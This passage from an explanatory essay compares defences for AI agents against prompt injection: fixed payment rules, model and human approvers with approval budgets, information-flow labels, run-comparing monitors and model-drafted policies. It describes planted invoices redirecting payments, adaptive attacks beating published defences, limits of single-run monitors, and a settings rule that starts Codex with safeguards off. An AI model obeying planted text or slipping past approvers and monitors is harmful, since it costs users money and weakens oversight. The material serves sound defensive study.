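In the real runs, however, the two sets of checks performed almost the same, because the small models didn't vary how they wrote their arguments. A company that tested only with those runs would have concluded that the naive checks were good enough. Fixed tests can therefore make rules, as well as models, look more reliable than they are. With rules, someone can at least read the code, find the missing case and fix it permanently.

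Human review appears only in the simulations. The simulated reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k counts earlier attempts and requests. At L = 0.6, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at first and 36% after ten earlier ones. Even the weaker figure is far better than the 13.6% among Anthropic's 1,053 testers.

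With no rules behind the reviewer, an agent fully under an attacker's control always got a severe action approved eventually, because it could keep asking. When the researchers removed the reviewer's tiredness from the formula and held the miss rate at 10%, the agent still succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, roughly the rate expected from 25 independent requests.

A simple remedy is an approval budget, a limit in code on how many requests may reach the person in one episode, after which the system refuses the rest automatically. For human review without a rule monitor, the simulation gives these results:

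| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe harmful action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

The exact percentages depend on the invented reviewer, but whenever each request has some chance of wrongful approval, allowing fewer requests gives an attacker fewer chances to succeed. The budget also needs to cover more than one episode, because at 17.3% per episode, an attacker who could start ten independent episodes would succeed at least once 85% of the time. Aljumaily and colleagues recommend a rate limit alongside the budget.

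In the simulation, taint tracking was useful for deciding when to ask a person. With task-limited permissions in place, asking about the most severe actions added nothing, because the rules had already blocked the unauthorised ones. Asking about lesser actions after the agent had read untrusted content cut average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. If the tracking failed completely, harm only returned to 0.69, because the rules still held. Missing rules were more damaging than failed tracking, and harm under the rules alone rose to 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being absent.

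### Attackers who study the defence

A fixed test set measures the average success rate of the attacks it contains, but an attacker needs only one success and can use attacks outside the set. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported were mostly near zero. Those defences mainly tried to make models resist or detect hostile text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a rule about bank accounts. It is still a strong reason to discount a near-zero miss rate for any approver that nobody has tested with attacks adapted to it.

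Auto mode has already failed outside the fixed set. In August 2026, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report that it had approved a harmful action, though he later agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had followed no planted instruction. One report can't establish how common such failures are, but it does show that someone could find a working attack within weeks even though none of the 720 attempts had succeeded.

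Anthropic warns in its system card that fixed datasets can create a false sense of security. Its adaptive tests partly address this by refining attacks through interaction with the agent's model, but a full test of the approver would also let the attacker refine them against the approver's verdicts.

### Compared with what users do now

Anthropic replies that the right comparison is with an average user clicking through prompts, and no one claims that such a user can withstand a determined attacker. The figures look much better by this standard. In the Trajectory Labs scenarios, moving from full access to Auto-review would have cut successful attacks on a Codex user from 137 to 42. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the zero result, but he accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions.

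Trajectory Labs didn't test human reviewers or payment rules, so we can't tell from its results whether a model does better or worse than either. Willison wants to find ways to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

Anthropic also points out that its adaptive tests favor the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the system's details, and each further attempt raises the chance that someone will notice. For example, twenty hostile invoices sent to one accounts department would probably attract attention.

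But the same system card explains that one planted text on a public page or in a shared document can affect every agent that processes it. An attacker could reach agents at 20,000 companies this way while trying each company only once. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, a rate far too low to detect in 720 runs, an average of two companies would lose money.

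## Can fixed rules capture what the user wants?

If Hartwell Paper really has moved to the account ending in 7734, the payment rule blocks a correct payment until someone confirms the change through a channel the email's author can't reach and updates the register. For a supplier that rarely changes banks, this takes one phone call.

The best objection to fixed rules is that much of an agent's work resembles the changed account more than the monthly payment. Requests are vague, the right action often depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, and nobody can list every legitimate case in advance.

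### When the answer is only in the file

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is nearly the same as the October invoice. The user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, and the account number appears only in that file. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran this task and the 15 others in the banking set under two kinds of rules. Their own system, also called NOMOS, turns a company's written policy into rules before the agent starts work. Its payment rule allows only recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history. The other system, Progent, has a model draft rules from each request.

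| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent. Twelve were in the bill-file task and a task where the user wrote "pay the bill, like last month", and the other four were in refund tasks. None of these requests named the recipient's account, so the rules drafted from them didn't restrict the recipient, and Progent allowed transfers to the attacker's account.

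NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in the bill-file task it also blocked the genuine payment. A rule based on past payments should work well for a request like "like last month", because the history contains the recipient, but it can't help when the recipient is new.

NOMOS's developers ran this comparison themselves. They could run only the version of Progent that drafts its own rules, and they used a fairly small open model to draft them. With 16 tasks, the difference between the two systems in harmless work could also be due to chance. The explanation for Progent's failures is more convincing than the ranking, because no drafting model can find an account number in a request that doesn't contain one.

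Designs that treat a whole source as untrusted have a similar difficulty. *ROPE* (2026) reports that PFI, a defence of this kind, lost two thirds of the tasks the undefended agent completed on AgentDyn, where outside content often determines the next step. ROPE instead checks each sensitive parameter in each task, using only the user's request to decide whether the user supplied the value. For the October invoice, this check would show that the user supplied no account. That is true whether the email is honest or hostile, so someone still has to specify which other source may supply it.

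### Permissions that nobody thought to include

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, measured how many legitimate needs a written policy misses. A language model wrote 600 work requests for a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate step, a model listed the permissions each request needed, such as reading email or querying a database. Noyan then compared these with the maximum permissions each department was allowed.

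Forty-six requests needed a permission their department lacked, and all were plausible. The engineers couldn't read email, for example, though they routinely received it from outside. Noyan mostly added permissions, but some requests involved work that should be done another way. Lawyers handling requests for personal data, for instance, were to go through the data team instead of querying the database themselves.

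After these changes, Noyan generated the requests again, and only 3 needs fell outside the permissions. This result probably overstates the revised policy's coverage, because the model could see that policy when it wrote the new requests. Even the first draft covered at least 92% of the requests, but at that rate an agent handling fifty requests a day could still run into about four gaps daily.

Some needs also become clear only during the work, as with Alice's to-do list. In Noyan's example, an agent reads a ticket about a fault and then finds it has to inspect and run the code. A system that sets permissions from the original request has to either interrupt this work or grant the extra permissions in advance.

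### What users do with rules

Users tired of interruptions tend to write very broad rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as allowing every command that starts with "python".

Very broad rules were common, although Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, about 97% of the people who had written a rule had one that allowed nearly anything. In the second, 48% did, or about 24% of all active users.

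Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule for "python" among "a sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic, though they give no percentage. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off.

A rule that allows "python" checks only one word of the command. But a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data over the network, so the rule permits almost everything the user's account can do. The rule is deterministic, so planted text can't change its result, but it already allows harmful programs. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a design for writing agent security rules in a logic language, states that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

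A rule that permits nearly everything adds little to a model's review. Even if an action needs approval from both, the model's verdict determines the outcome in almost every case.

These figures are good evidence that we shouldn't expect users to write sound rules while they work. They are weaker evidence about rules that a company writes for everyone, such as the one for supplier payments.

### Harm within a permitted action

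A narrow, correctly written rule can still permit harm, such as the false status report in the November 2026 comparison. Similarly, if a rule lets the agent email Hartwell Paper, planted text could lead it to falsely tell the supplier that the company disputes the October invoice.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) objects that CaMeL's policy for sending email can't stop an attack that changes only what the email says, for example by adding an advertisement. The policy restricts only where data goes, by requiring that the recipients come from the user and that each of them be allowed to read the contents.

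Payments to approved recipients can be harmful too. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs with NOMOS, the agent followed planted instructions to send money to a payee already in the account's history. When Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. The attack success rate was still 0% in both sets of runs because the attacker received nothing, but the user would have made an unwanted payment. A rule that also required an open order for the same amount, like the one for Hartwell Paper, would probably have stopped most of these payments.

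Code can't easily determine whether a report is true or a message is misleading. AgentWatcher gives this job to a model guided by written rules, which is a good use for a model that can block actions but not authorize them. Integrity labels can also help, since a reader who sees that a report is labeled untrusted at least knows that outside text may have influenced it.

### Harm that no single action reveals

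If the company updates its order records only overnight, an agent could pay Hartwell Paper's October invoice twice in one afternoon, and both payments would satisfy the rule. This case is easy to fix, because code can record the first payment and refuse the second.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of memory helps. An agent running on Qwen3-30B was given a task in which several disclosures, each permissible by itself, could together exceed what the user had agreed to share. The agent overshared in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 with a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose. It never overshared with a guard that kept a running total of disclosures, and that guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. An agent running on Gemma 4 never overshared, even without a guard.

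Some violations can't be found by looking at one run, even if the guard stores all of it. For example, a single rejection letter doesn't show that an employer discriminates. To test for discrimination, an investigator can send two applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and compare the answers.

Agents can raise the same problem when they have access to confidential information that they may not use for a particular purpose. Pandey and colleagues express the requirement as a condition on any two runs, t and t′:

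low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⟹ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

The term low is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and hi is the sensitive information. D(hi) is the part of that information the agent may use, and α(obs) is the relevant part of what the agent discloses. If two runs match in everything the agent may use, the agent must disclose the same relevant information in both.

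They prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this condition. Because any run matches itself, a single run always satisfies the condition, so a monitor that never flags a compliant run can't flag any run.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so the limit applies to fixed rules, models and people. The limit follows almost directly from defining the violation as a difference between two runs. The condition about false alarms matters in practice because a rule that blocked every disclosure after the agent had read confidential information would prevent the violations but also stop much legitimate work.

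Pandey and colleagues also suggest comparing runs, either live or in a later audit. Because agents vary randomly from run to run, this gives only statistical evidence. Writing each disclosure using only the information the purpose allows would be safer, because the rest couldn't affect it.

They then gave nine language models the role of judge, using ten scenarios with three repetitions each:

- When the judges saw one action at a time, eight of them approved every action in the violating runs. Kimi K2.6 blocked something in 3 of 30 cases, but it also did so in 1 of 30 harmless cases.
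- All nine blocked an openly unauthorised action in 30 of 30 cases.
- When the same models saw both runs together, eight recognised the violation in all 30 cases, and Llama 4 Maverick did in 17.

The theorem predicts the approvals, because the judges lacked the information needed to identify a violation. The repetitions add little, since the researchers used the models' least random setting. The useful finding is that most of the models recognised the problem once they could compare the runs.

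Pandey and colleagues also examined the published designs of six guards, including CaMeL and FIDES, and found that none compares runs. They didn't test the guards' code. How often agents commit such violations is uncertain. In an 80-run test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none, which puts its rate in that task below about 4%.

This limit matters mainly for confidential information. It is no reason to prefer a model to a rule for the October transfer, because one run is enough to show that the account differs from the register.

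### Letting a model write the policy

A company can avoid writing rules for thousands of tasks by having a model draft them. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed Conseca, a framework in which a model writes a policy for each task from trusted information and ordinary code enforces it.

The model has to draft the policy before it reads the email, or the attacker can influence which actions the code will permit. The developer also has to be strict about what counts as trusted, since an outsider may have chosen a file's name or an email's subject line.

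Drafting the policy early protects it from planted text, but the model can still make mistakes when writing it. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model turn 372 written access rules into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results were correct, compared with 50.3% for a staged process that extracted the parts of each rule, restricted the model to known terms and ran automatic tests.

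A policy counted as correct only if it compiled, met style checks, and passed tests of both what it should allow and what it should refuse. Some failures were therefore harmless style errors, but others were more serious. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" could become a rule for every nurse. The single prompt translated only 37.5% of prohibitions into working ones, compared with 87.5% for the staged process.

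Yu and colleagues also found rules that blocked too much. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop because the rules couldn't work as written. A larger model also drafted rules that relied on information its tools don't accept.

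These checks compare each draft with the list of tools, without using another model. NOMOS can also replay the rules against records of past work, which revealed one rule that refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs. With the checked rules, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke company policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The test included no attacks, but it shows that rules drafted by a model can work well after careful checking.

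The checks can't establish that a rule means what its author intended. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, one compiled rule was weaker than the written policy it came from and let an attacker's change through.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov using draft rules that no person had reviewed. On AgentDyn, the agent completed 53.3% of harmless tasks under rules drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro, compared with 60.0% under reviewed rules drafted by GPT-5.5. Under rules from two other models, it completed only 31.7% and 28.3%. No more than 0.7% of attacks succeeded in any test. The unreviewed drafts also had fewer examples and rounds of revision, so the lack of review may not explain the whole difference.

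These drafts were too strict, whereas many of Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's were too permissive. This may be because ActGov uses attack examples and a solver, which both push the drafts towards refusal. A company should therefore test a generated policy on payments it wants to make as well as those it wants to stop.

If a model changes the policy after reading an email, an attacker's text in that email can influence what the agent is allowed to do. Progent requires approval for added permissions, but if the approver is a model that also reads the email, the text can influence both the proposed permission and its approval.

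Using a model to extract facts while the agent works, as ActGov does, carries a smaller version of the same risk. The risk is greatest when the model's answer alone can turn a refusal into an approval.

Noyan's design limits the risk better. A model chooses the permissions for each task from those that fixed rules allow the department, and other rules remove dangerous combinations. A manipulated model could grant more than the task needs, but not more than the rules allow. For supplier payments, a model could narrow the list of registered accounts to the one it thinks the invoice concerns, but no text in the email could add 7734 to the list.

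### Which products use labels or capabilities?

By late 2026, Microsoft had gone furthest in bringing these designs into widely used products, but its versions were still experimental. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, though developers have to switch it on.

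Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line. The option covers selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet support tools from other servers. GitHub can also attach labels to the data it sends to agents if the user enables them in settings.

A writer at the security company Sophos claimed in SC Media in 2026 that no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or similar designs, citing Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot's agent as examples. Microsoft's work is only a partial exception because it is an experimental option that users must find and enable. It isn't clear whether Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic had added comparable labels to their own agents by late 2026. Claude Code and Codex do have fixed rules and sandboxes, but those don't record where an account number came from.

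Microsoft acknowledges that in its first version, Agent Framework treats a tool's output as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. If the email tool were unlabelled, the attacker's account number would count as trusted data and pass the check.

The labels can also be too restrictive. If a developer turns off the default setting that hides untrusted text from the main model, one outside email makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. Developers can have the system ask a person for approval instead of refusing, but an agent that reads email all day could then send that person many requests.
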